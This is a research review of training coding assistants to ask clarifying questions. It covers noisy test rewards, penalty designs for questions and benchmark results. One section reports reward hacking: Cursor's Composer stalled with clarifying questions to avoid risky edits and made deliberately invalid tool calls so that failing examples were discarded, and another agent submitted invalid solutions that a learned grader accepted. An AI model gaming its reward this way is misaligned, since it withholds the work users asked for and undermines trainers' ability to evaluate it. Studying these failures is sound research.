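Reversing every test result in a group flips the sign of all its advantages, but the nine groups in ten that are unaffected outweigh that. Separate errors are harder to outweigh because they affect most groups. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, a group of eight rollouts with three tests each has a 92% chance of at least one wrong result among its 24, so nearly every comparison is slightly off. Several of these figures come from only one or two training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

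Flaky tests can affect one rollout in a group or all of them. An overloaded machine might cause a single rollout to fail, which distorts the comparison with the others. If a package server goes down and every rollout fails, the rewards are all equal, so GRPO learns nothing from the group and the only harm is wasted computation.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) find noisy data much more harmful. At least 16% of the answers labeled wrong in an earlier dataset were right, which had made training on bad data look better than it was. After they removed those answers, a mathematics model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers. For database queries, where the errors were real human mistakes, models trained on the original data scored 5 to 12 points lower than models trained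 on a corrected version.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that much of the disagreement disappears once you account for the type of error. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, whereas a random false failure affects a different rollout each time. Zhu and Kang's results are therefore a better guide to overly narrow tests and coverage gaps than to flaky tests.

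Even for random errors, the amount a model can tolerate varies. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Whether noise lowers final accuracy is also less settled than the phrase "rate, not fate" suggests. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a lower final accuracy under noise, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues' more optimistic prediction assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO normally includes that penalty, and with it their equations also give a lower final accuracy, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty.

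None of these experiments involved a conversation with a developer. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading errors for agents that work over many steps, and nobody seems to have measured how flaky tests affect the questions an assistant learns to ask. ColBench would suit such an experiment because researchers could add false failures to short functions whose real test results are probably stable.

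Anyone training an assistant this way would have to separate test noise from variation in the conversation, which they can do by rerunning the tests on saved code. The assistant can write different code on each attempt, and the simulated developer can word its answers differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. When Ding and colleagues reran the tests on stored patches, the results rarely differed from those on record, so most of that variation probably comes from the agents.

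### Repeated runs and quarantine

The simplest remedy is to run the tests several times and take a majority vote. *Large Language Monkeys* used 11 runs for each solution to a task with flaky tests. With three runs of the ten flaky shipping tests, voting on the overall verdict lowers the false-fail rate from 18.3% to 8.8%. Voting on each test separately lowers it to 1.2%, because the same test would have to fail in at least two of the three runs.

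Rerunning the tests can add little time to a rollout. In timings from *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) for a standard container setup, preparing the environment took 67 seconds, the agent's work 350 seconds and the final tests 16 seconds. Two more test runs would add about 8%. Reruns help less if whatever made the test fail is still present. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites earlier work in which a common tool's automatic reruns confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

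Accepting the code if any run passes would take even less compute, since only failures need repeating. But a program that fails half the time because of a real concurrency bug would pass at least one of three runs 87.5% of the time. The trainer can't tell from the changing results alone whether the fault is in the test or in the assistant's code.

Quarantine removes unstable tasks before training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes keeping only tasks whose test results stay the same over repeated runs, and *SWE-Bench++* (2025) runs the reference solution in three separate containers. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks, uses six fresh containers. The unfinished code must fail in two, and the reference solution must pass in the other four.

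A few runs miss many flaky tests. The flaky shipping suite would pass four times in a row 45% of the time, and detecting the flakiness with 95% probability would take 15 runs. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) used 400 reruns to find flaky tests. Doing that for thousands of training tasks would take a lot of compute, and it still wouldn't detect a test that is stable with the reference solution but flaky with a slower correct one. Running the tests repeatedly on several different correct solutions would be a better check.

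Removing flaky tests also weakens the reward for asking useful questions. *230,439 Test Failures Later* points out that such tests can detect real defects. If quarantine removes most tests of time limits, dates and concurrent orders, the remaining tests will consistently under-check those areas, and the assistant will gain little by asking about them. Repairing a flaky test is better where possible, for instance by giving it a fixed date instead of today's.

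### Stable environments

A trainer can prevent some flakiness by fixing package versions and storing a snapshot of the whole environment. Results can also depend on whether the environment is a fresh copy. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), a step that had worked in the agent's container failed in a new one for 108 of 198 tasks, usually because it relied on something the agent had left behind. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which shared storage let edits from one experiment appear in the evaluation of another. Giving each job private storage solved this.

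Fixing the environment too tightly can make tests reject correct code, which has the same effect on the assistant as an over-narrow test. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a package store with only the packages the reference solution needed, and ran the tests without network access. On tasks chosen because the reference solution changed its packages, the tests rejected 6 of 15 previously accepted patches. All six passed once the packages they needed were available. On one task, patches from three models used versions of a library that the reference solution didn't include.

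More time and memory also help, up to a point. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of work by Anthropic, reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources. Providing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented false failures, while providing more than that let agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits in version 4.0. If the developer requires fast code, though, a very generous time limit stops the tests from checking speed.

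When the infrastructure fails, the trainer should repeat the rollout instead of scoring it 0. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* reports that a server fault caused about 20% of the episodes in the affected batches to go missing, and the researchers collected them again. Dropping failed rollouts would be riskier in conversational training because, if long conversations fail more often, the remaining data contain too few rollouts in which the assistant asked several questions. Timeouts need separate treatment, since the code may already be finished. Of the timed-out trials that were graded in *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% passed.

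### Corrected rewards

If a trainer knows the error rates, it can replace the reward $R$ with

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{R-b}{1-a-b}$$

whose average is $p$, the true probability of success. For the flaky shipping tests, a pass would count as 1.22 and a failure as 0. This restores the balance between the test reward and a penalty for questions. Without such a penalty it has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the scaling within each group cancels it. Gupta and Joshi note that the published methods therefore apply their corrections after that step.

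They report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with one such method on real checkers, and up to 6.7 points with another. Zhu and Kang found no meaningful gain when the errors depended on the question. A correction also can't identify which failures were false, so a correct rollout that failed by chance still counts as a failure. If slow code fails more often than fast code, a single value of $a$ leaves that bias in place.

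### Predicting test results with a model

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the tests during training. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands, and another predicts the test report and the final pass or fail. Both models have access to the reference solution, which the agent can't see. Ordinary file operations still run in a simple sandbox. This removes the burden of maintaining thousands of containers, along with their crashes and timeouts.

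The agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was scored with real tests and solved 52.0% of SWE-bench Verified after imitating successful attempts and 55.0% after reinforcement learning with predicted rewards. In a separate comparison, imitation data from the simulated environment (52.2%) worked about as well as data from real containers (51.4%).

The predicted rewards are noisier than most flaky test suites. The 32-billion-parameter reward model's predictions matched the real test result 75.4% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected 23% of patches that passed the real tests and accepted about 27% of those that failed. If those errors were random, $1-a-b$ would be about 0.5, which would halve the value of every question.

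A reward model's errors are unlikely to be random, because the model reads the code it grades. When Sun and colleagues used a version that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned after about 20 training steps to submit short, invalid solutions that the model accepted. The version that reasoned first didn't show this problem. In conversational training, a predicted reward could also favour code that looks like the reference solution, even in details the developer never mentioned.

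## What trained assistants learn to ask

An assistant trained only on hidden tests should learn to ask a question whenever the answer would make its code more likely to pass. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way on HumanEvalComm's incomplete Python problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated developer. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the final code passed, or 0 if the conversation ran out of turns.

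### A budget for questions

Rajput and Vogelstein didn't fix a penalty per question. They set a budget $d$, the average number of questions allowed per conversation, and an automatic rule adjusted the penalty weight $\lambda$ to meet it. After each batch of 32 conversations with an average of $\bar{q}$ questions, the rule was

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar{q} - d)$$

with $\lambda$ kept between 0 and 10. Under a budget of 0.75, a batch that averages 1.1 questions raises $\lambda$ by 0.035. The simulated developer also counts the separate questions in each message, so the assistant can't save anything by putting four of them into one.

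| Budget | Questions per problem | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 (two runs) | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 (two runs) | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 (two runs) | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

In both runs, the model trained with a budget of 0.75 asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 were too tight, and the models trained with them did worse than the untrained one.

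With budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 questions per problem, $\lambda$ stayed at 0, so these runs in effect trained on the test reward alone. They did no better than a budget of 1.0. $\lambda$ would have risen if a batch had averaged more questions than the budget, so the model can't have asked many more than 1.5 per problem, even with no penalty for asking. This may not hold elsewhere, since each of these problems has at most three faults, which leaves little to ask about. The training update also skips the tokens where the model chooses between asking and answering, so the reward changes that choice only indirectly.

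Training improved the model's questions. One problem statement is cut off just after the request for a sum of squared numbers. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, got no useful answer and submitted the number 0. The model trained with a budget of 1.0 asked what the task was, learned that it had to round each number up before squaring it, and wrote code that passed every test. On another problem, with two missing details, the trained model asked about both, while the untrained model asked about only one and passed 85% of the tests.

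The counting rule favours broad questions, because a request to describe a function's full behaviour counts as one question. An assistant could learn all four requirements of `shipping_cost` this way, but a real developer might leave some of them out when answering.

Some of the gain doesn't come from asking questions. With a budget of 1.0, the share of tests passed rose from 73.7% to 81.1% in conversations with no questions, and from 67.8% to 77.4% in conversations with one. The comparison is rough because the trained and untrained models didn't ask about the same problems. In one example, the untrained model wrote the correct formula for a triangle's area but didn't put it in a function, so it scored 0.

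### Charging for the developer's effort

A budget counts all questions equally, although some take a developer much longer to answer than others. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, price questions by the effort they cause. Their 36-billion-parameter agent receives a vague version of a software issue, about 11 words long on average instead of 194, and has to find the functions that need changing. The task reward is the match between its list and the correct one, so it doesn't come from hidden tests. GPT-5-Nano plays the user and sorts each question by effort:

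- **Low:** the original issue contains the answer. If all questions are of this kind, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05.
- **Medium:** the issue doesn't contain the answer, and the user has to think before admitting that they don't know. Each such question costs 0.1.
- **High:** the user would have to read code or documentation to answer. Each such question costs 0.5.

If the shipping developer never chose an error text, asking for it would cost 0.1, while asking about the free-shipping threshold would cost nothing.

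In preliminary experiments, the effort charges changed the agent's questions a great deal:

| Reward for questions | Questions per task | Good questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 93% |

The number of good questions also fell, from 2.39 per task to 0.72 with penalties alone and 1.02 with the bonus. The penalties therefore removed some useful questions along with the bad ones, and the bonus restored a few of the useful ones.

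In the main experiments, adding rewards for low user effort and for respecting preferences, such as one question at a time, had little effect on the final task score. With all three rewards, the agent's task score rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and the share of sessions with low user effort rose from 44% to 76%. With the task reward alone, the task score reached 56.8, but the share of low-effort sessions fell slightly to 42%. Sun and colleagues also found that, without the effort reward, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer.

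With the full reward, the agent learned to tell vague issues from precise ones. It went from asking questions on 50% of vague issues to asking on 100%, while still seldom asking on precise ones. Medium-effort questions became more common early in training and then rarer. Conversations in *InfoPO* similarly grew longer and then shorter.

The training formula limits each conversation's total reward to between 0 and 1, so an attempt that scores 0 on the task can't fall any lower, however many questions the assistant asks. This works much like subtracting the penalty for questions only when the code passes, and it may matter for weak assistants.

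The effort labels depend on what the original issue contains, but real people know other things. When 33 programmers worked with the trained agent, it asked questions in 98% of sessions. Some complained that its questions were too general or that it kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

### CLARITI and its six kinds of missing information

Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the task result out of the reward. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, writes a single list of questions about an incomplete issue. GPT-5 answers them using the full issue, and a separate agent then writes the fix.

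To design the reward, the researchers first took 112 issues that experts had rated as badly underspecified and sorted the experts' complaints into six categories.

| Category | Example of a missing detail | Missing in | Share of estimated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | stack trace | 65% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | which function to change | 37% | 0.184 |
| Expected behaviour | correct return value | 33% | 0.105 |
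| External references | linked documentation | 15% | 0.065 |
| Reproduction steps | command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 |
| Version or environment | Python version | 3% | 0.163 |

The paper is inconsistent about which category of information is most often missing. Its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text reverses the figures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that the most commonly missing information isn't the most important. If the table is right, that claim is wrong, because error information is both the most commonly missing and the most important.

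To estimate each category's importance, they ran the agent on 700 issues with some categories removed. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7%. They then fitted three statistical models that predict success from the categories present, and calculated Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much one category changes the prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the other categories. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), and external references had the lowest (0.036).

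The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not a ranking. There are other reasons for caution. They averaged absolute values, so a category that made failure more likely would score as high as one that made success more likely. The statistical models were also right only a little more often than a trivial rule might be. Their accuracy was above 80%, but if 23.7% of attempts succeed, always predicting failure is right 76.3% of the time. (The paper puts that baseline at 52%, which doesn't fit its own success rate.)

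The researchers also compared answerable and unanswerable questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. Answerable questions tend to ask for something the user can see or copy, such as a stack trace, a version number or a ten-line script that shows the bug. Unanswerable ones ask about the program's internals, such as the order in which its middleware runs.

### CLARITI's reward and results

CLARITI started from Qwen3-8B, which first imitated 3,000 examples. Training then continued with GRPO on 1,000 issues, with eight lists of questions for each. A larger model judged every list in four stages:

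1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the incomplete issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble other questions in the list or in lists for other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the questions' categories.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A list of questions that scores below 0.5 for non-redundancy or diversity gets zero for all later stages. This order keeps the assistant from easily earning credit for answerability with questions that the incomplete issue already answers, since the full issue always answers them too.

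The paper gives two sets of category weights, but only one fits the relevance scores it reports. That set weights error information at 1.0, expected behaviour at 0.58 and external references at 0.23. With these weights, a list with one perfect question about the error earns the full reward of 1. Adding an equally good question about expected behaviour lowers the relevance score to 0.79 and the reward to about 0.95, even if the agent needs both answers.

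Vijayvargiya and colleagues then tested the questions on 250 incomplete issues, with the same agent writing every fix.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
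| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so the two are level, but it needed far fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap in performance between asking no questions and having the full issue. A larger share of its questions sought error information (26.4%, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's), and a smaller share sought reproduction steps (19.6%, compared with 30.2%). On a bug that put unwanted spaces into PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. On a plotting bug where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, CLARITI asked nothing.

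Most of CLARITI's questions were still unanswerable. It asked 3.0 questions per issue, and the agent got roughly one useful answer, compared with nearly two from GPT-5's longer lists.

The version without the answerability reward solved hardly more issues than an agent that got no answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. The table supports this only weakly, because removing that reward lowered the share of answerable questions by 3 points but the success rate by 12. The version without the relevance reward got about as many useful answers per issue, yet it solved 32.0% of issues. Either something besides the number of useful answers also changed, or part of the 12-point drop is due to chance.

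### Why CLARITI's reward left out the tests

Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided against rewarding CLARITI when the agent's fix passed the tests, partly because of the computation required. Every list of questions would need its own agent run of up to 30 steps, or 8,000 runs for one pass through the 1,000 issues. That is a lot for a university group, but a company with a system like Amazon's could manage it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to short functions like those in ColBench, because the assistant only has to write one function and run ten tests.

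Their other reason is that a pass or fail doesn't show why a question helped. This is a weakness of the terminal reward. CLARITI's questions raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 36.8%, and detecting even that difference reliably would take around 150 runs with the questions and 150 without. Comparing two decent lists of questions reliably would take many more, whereas a judge that scores each list directly gives a usable signal every time.

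But that signal is only as accurate as the researchers' theory of what matters. In the shipping example, all four hidden requirements are expected behaviour, so CLARITI's relevance score would value the threshold question and the empty-basket question equally. The fractional test reward values them at 0.32 and 0.01. It also depends on whether the agent could use the answer, which isn't part of a judge's score for the question. However, a judge can reward a question about a requirement that no test checks.

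Nobody seems to have trained the same question writer with both rewards. For short functions, the test reward seems better because runs take little compute and it needs no category weights. For repositories, it might make sense to reward questions first, while most fixes still fail, and switch to test results later.

### Questions as a way to avoid writing code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that its coding model, Composer, had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on its work with real users. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits and how users responded to them, so Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave it a reason to stop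 asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Composer had previously learned a similar way to avoid negative rewards. The team originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

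This reward came from edits and user reactions, not from hidden tests. If the reward is instead a final test score of 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else, an assistant that stalls by asking questions until it runs out of turns scores 0, while submitting even poor code gives it some chance of a 1. However, the test reward doesn't discourage stalling on tasks the assistant never solves, because failing code also scores 0.

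Small changes to the setup could bring the problem back, for example if failing code scored −1, as it does in RLEF, but a conversation that ran out of turns scored 0. Code that passes with probability $p$ would have an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so submitting would be worthwhile only if $p$ were above 0.5. A weak programmer whose code passes 15% of the time even with every answer would have an expected reward of −0.70, and would score higher by asking questions until the turns ran out.

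Discarding unfinished conversations would have a similar effect. In a GRPO group with one pass, two failures and two conversations that ran out of turns, each failure and each unfinished conversation gets an advantage of −0.5 if all five count. If the trainer drops the unfinished ones, each failure gets −0.71 and the assistant isn't penalized for stalling. Scoring every unfinished conversation as a failure, as Rajput and Vogelstein did, closes both loopholes.

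Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated training of a later version, which rewards correct and concise code along with good communication. It also subtracts a length penalty,

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve's shape. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, for instance, the first unit of $x$ costs 0.5 and the tenth only 0.009. If each question adds a turn, a question in a short task costs much more than the same question in a long one. This suits simple requests, but it could put an assistant off asking about a short function with several hidden requirements, like `shipping_cost`.

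Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing magnifies small differences in behaviour when all rollouts are equally correct. Without the division, a penalty of 0.001 per question stays small instead of eliminating every question that doesn't help the code pass. Separate evaluations measure how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

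### Too many questions, too few, or too late

Assistants don't always over-ask when questions carry no penalty. Without penalties, Sun and colleagues' agent asked 4.65 questions per task, while Rajput and Vogelstein's model stayed at around 1.5 or below. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since an 11-word description of a bug in a large repository leaves far more to ask about than a Python exercise with one to three faults. Over-asking becomes a stable habit when asking itself benefits the assistant, as it did when Composer could put off a risky edit by asking a question.

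Assistants can learn to ask too few questions when the question budget is very tight, when they train on complete requests, or when asking carries a fixed penalty while they are still too weak at programming to use the answers. Trinh and colleagues found that leading models of early 2026 missed most of the gaps in deliberately incomplete programming tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about 27% of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.6 about 35%. The models' training isn't public, so it's unclear which cause applies.

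Trinh and colleagues score questions with a measure that penalises both faults. If $P$ is the share of questions that target a missing detail and $R$ is the share of missing details that the questions cover, the score is

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that covers 80% of the details by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this measure improved its questions and its success on the tasks. But the measure weights all missing details equally. For `shipping_cost`, an assistant that asks about three of the four requirements scores 86% whether it skips the empty basket or the threshold.

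Whether the test reward encourages an assistant to ask early depends on the task. In the shipping conversation, the assistant writes its code once, at the end, so an answer about the threshold helps as much in the fourth turn as in the first. The test reward gives it no reason to ask early unless the developer might leave. In a repository, a late answer can mean redoing work, so the test reward encourages asking early. A designer can also reward timing directly. Some of Sun and colleagues' simulated users answer questions only at the start, and an agent that asks them anything later loses a full point.

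Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a late answer costs. They removed details from tasks, switched off the agents' ability to ask, and supplied the missing information at a set point in the work. These are their results on 18 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, as the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| What was missing | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% |
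|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| An input, such as a data source | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| A constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

Early answers helped most, but even very late ones were better than none. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. That did happen in some cases on MCP-Atlas, a set of shorter tasks with software tools. When an input was missing, 25% of cases succeeded with an answer after 90% of the work, compared with 33% with no answer. MCP-Atlas also had the steepest loss for a missing goal, with success falling from 78% when the answer came after 10% of the work to 50% when it came after 30%.

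Models from late 2025 tended to ask later than that. In simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, around the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues didn't train any of these models, so we can't tell from the figures what the models would have learned from a test reward.

Some gaps only become visible during the work, so an assistant can't ask about everything at the start. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. For work of this kind, an assistant should probably confirm the goal before it starts and ask about missing details as it finds them.

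## Performance on real repositories and with real developers

An assistant trained on ColBench writes functions of up to 50 lines for a simulated developer who can look up every answer in the reference solution. Paid programming usually involves larger programs and clients who haven't worked out every detail. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant on short functions with hidden tests as the reward and then tried it on whole projects, so the evidence on whether the skill carries over is indirect.

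In the closest experiment, Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding planted gaps in its tasks, not for passing tests. Training only on database queries also improved the model's questions about software repositories, and training on repositories improved its questions about databases. These gains were smaller than those on the kind of task the model had practised, and each test set had only 30 tasks. Even so, part of knowing when to ask seems to carry over between kinds of code.

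The other evidence comes from benchmarks that evaluate existing models without training them. These benchmarks show how much asking questions helps on larger projects and why a well-informed agent can still fail, but they can't show what models learn when the reward is passing unit tests.

### One hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, is the most detailed of these benchmarks. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to extract 512 important requirements, about five per task, from the opening requests and the recorded messages between clients and freelancers. They replaced the clients' data and accounts with made-up records and local services. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked that the requirements, quiz questions and tests were consistent with one another.

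The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of project files. The evaluation has four steps.

1. The agent inspects the files and questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. A second model reviews each reply before the agent sees it. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but it can't start coding yet.
2. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the system saves the conversation and starts two separate runs from it.
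3. In one run, the agent writes the program without further help from the client. Hidden acceptance tests then check the program, and the agent scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
4. In the other run, the agent takes a quiz with one question per requirement. A model grades each answer as correct (1 point), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0), without knowing how the code did in the tests.

The two runs are separate because a quiz question can reveal a requirement. For example, an agent that reads "What should happen when a basket goes to a country without a rate?" learns that the client cares about unknown countries.

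Apart from the quiz, this setup matches the training on short functions. The agent asks questions, then writes code, then receives an all-or-nothing score. It is also instructed to find out how the client will run the program and what inputs and outputs to expect. Because the client can answer these questions, a test that requires an exact command name is checking a hidden requirement and isn't too narrow.

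The researchers also ran each task's tests on a second correct implementation, to catch tests that were too narrow, and on a deliberately wrong one, to catch gaps in coverage. Every correct program passed and every wrong one failed.

But each wrong program broke only one requirement, so the researchers tried violations of only 100 of the 512, and the tests for the other 412 could still have gaps. And one alternative program can't show that the tests accept every valid solution.

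### What the questions were worth

Of the nine models compared, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%) and GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest (39%). There were 100 tasks, so Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 (63%) could be due to chance.

The researchers also varied what the agent could find out, and when, for two of the cheaper models. The table shows the share of tasks passed and the quiz score, both in percent.

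| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna: quiz | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks | GLM-5.3 Flash: quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request and files only | 6 | 41.4 | 5 | 35.1 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 71.8 | 39 | 73.2 |
| Questions before and during coding | 26 | 59.0 | 13 | 50.9 |
| Full requirements from the start | 75 | 93.1 | 71 | 96.2 |

For Luna, asking questions before coding closed 62% of the performance gap between having only the request and having the full requirements. Part of the remaining gap comes from stopping too early. By the time the agents ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the opening request, depending on the model. No penalty or question limit forced the agents to stop. They could sometimes work out the rest from partial answers or the project files, but evidently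 not always.

Luna also failed 25% of the tasks when it had every requirement from the start. If training used these tasks, those failures would lower the reward for good questions too.

More surprisingly, the third row shows that agents that could keep asking while they coded did much worse than agents that had to finish asking first. Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked beforehand, and another 7 only when it could ask throughout. *SWE-Clar* suggests that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when questions and code changes alternate. The quiz scores fell as well, so the agents ended up knowing less about what the client wanted, and they may have started coding before they had asked enough. Either way, an assistant that has practised asking all its questions before coding may need separate practice at revising half-finished work.

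### What the quiz reveals about failed tests

Models with higher quiz scores also passed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. Better questions could explain this, but so could general ability, since a stronger model probably does better at both.

When a model explained a requirement correctly, its code passed that requirement's tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Knowing the requirement therefore helps a great deal, but for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the models gave a correct explanation and still wrote code that failed the tests.

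In one such case, Luna explained that malformed historical data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its code first converted any input into a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the program raised no error. In another task, Luna's explanation left out what a filter should return when nothing matches, but its code returned the required empty list.

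A failed test alone doesn't show whether the agent never learned a requirement or learned it and then coded it wrongly. The shipping assistant that knew the threshold but wrote `total > 50` would answer the quiz question correctly and still fail all four threshold tests.

This kind of failure makes up a larger share of the total for stronger models. GPT-6 Astra's code failed the tests for about 11% of the requirements, and it had explained roughly two thirds of those correctly. GLM-5.3 Flash's code failed for about 23%, and it had explained only a third of those correctly. As assistants improve, a reward of 0 therefore becomes a weaker sign of whether they asked the right questions, and training on it will more often discourage useful questions.

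For 2.3% to 5.7% of requirements, the code passed although the agent's quiz answers showed that it had misunderstood the requirement or couldn't explain it. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, which a test reward would give full credit. In other cases, the agent may have worked out the right behaviour while coding.

The all-or-nothing score also doesn't show partial success. Astra's code met 88.5% of the requirements on average, but only 67% of its programs met all of them. If failures were independent and each task had five requirements, about 54% of programs would meet them all, so the failures must cluster in particular tasks.

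Luna graded the quiz, which is a weakness because it also played the client, reviewed the client's replies and competed as one of the nine agents. Manual checks of a sample agreed with Luna's grades.

### Results from six other benchmarks

Six other benchmarks also withhold information from the agent. Their tasks, models and simulated users differ, so their scores aren't comparable with one another. Five of them measured the effect of the missing information or the conversation, and all five found that missing requirements lower success or that conversation raises it.

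In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which uses self-contained programming problems, ambiguous wording sharply lowered every model's rate of correct first attempts, and clarification recovered part of the loss. *Ambig-SWE* uses repository issues with missing details and reports that interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with no interaction.

Those two benchmarks use fairly complete requests with some details missing. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the simulated developer starts with only a brief outline, inspects the agent's code, and adds requirements one at a time. The best models solved about 50% of the tasks when given full instructions and about 25% in conversation. A language model labelled the causes of 287 failures. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels, and another 12% were for requirements the simulated developer had never mentioned.

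An assistant is unlikely to forget the developer's answers when writing `shipping_cost`, because all four fit on one screen. In these longer conversations, GPT-5.5 took an average of 425 steps per task. Training on short functions gives an assistant no practice in remembering an answer for that long.

HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, puts three to five gaps in each task, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass. On its software tasks, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 69.1% within three attempts when it had every detail, but only 9.4% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. (The paper's text gives the best score as 12%.)

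Much of the loss can come from how agents conduct the conversation. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) prompted agents to list the details they needed, mark the unknown ones and fill them in by talking to the user. This raised the average share of issues solved across four models from 32.9% with a standard agent to 46.9%. The gain came without training, so researchers should compare a trained assistant with a well-prompted one before attributing any improvement to training.

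Asking more questions didn't always help. For one simple fix, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the simulated user answered two. One of the unanswered questions was about invalid inputs. GPT-5 never asked it again and wrote code that ignored such inputs, but the user wanted an error. The smaller GPT-5 mini asked two useful questions on the same task. An assistant that puts all its questions in one message to save turns could have the same problem with real people.

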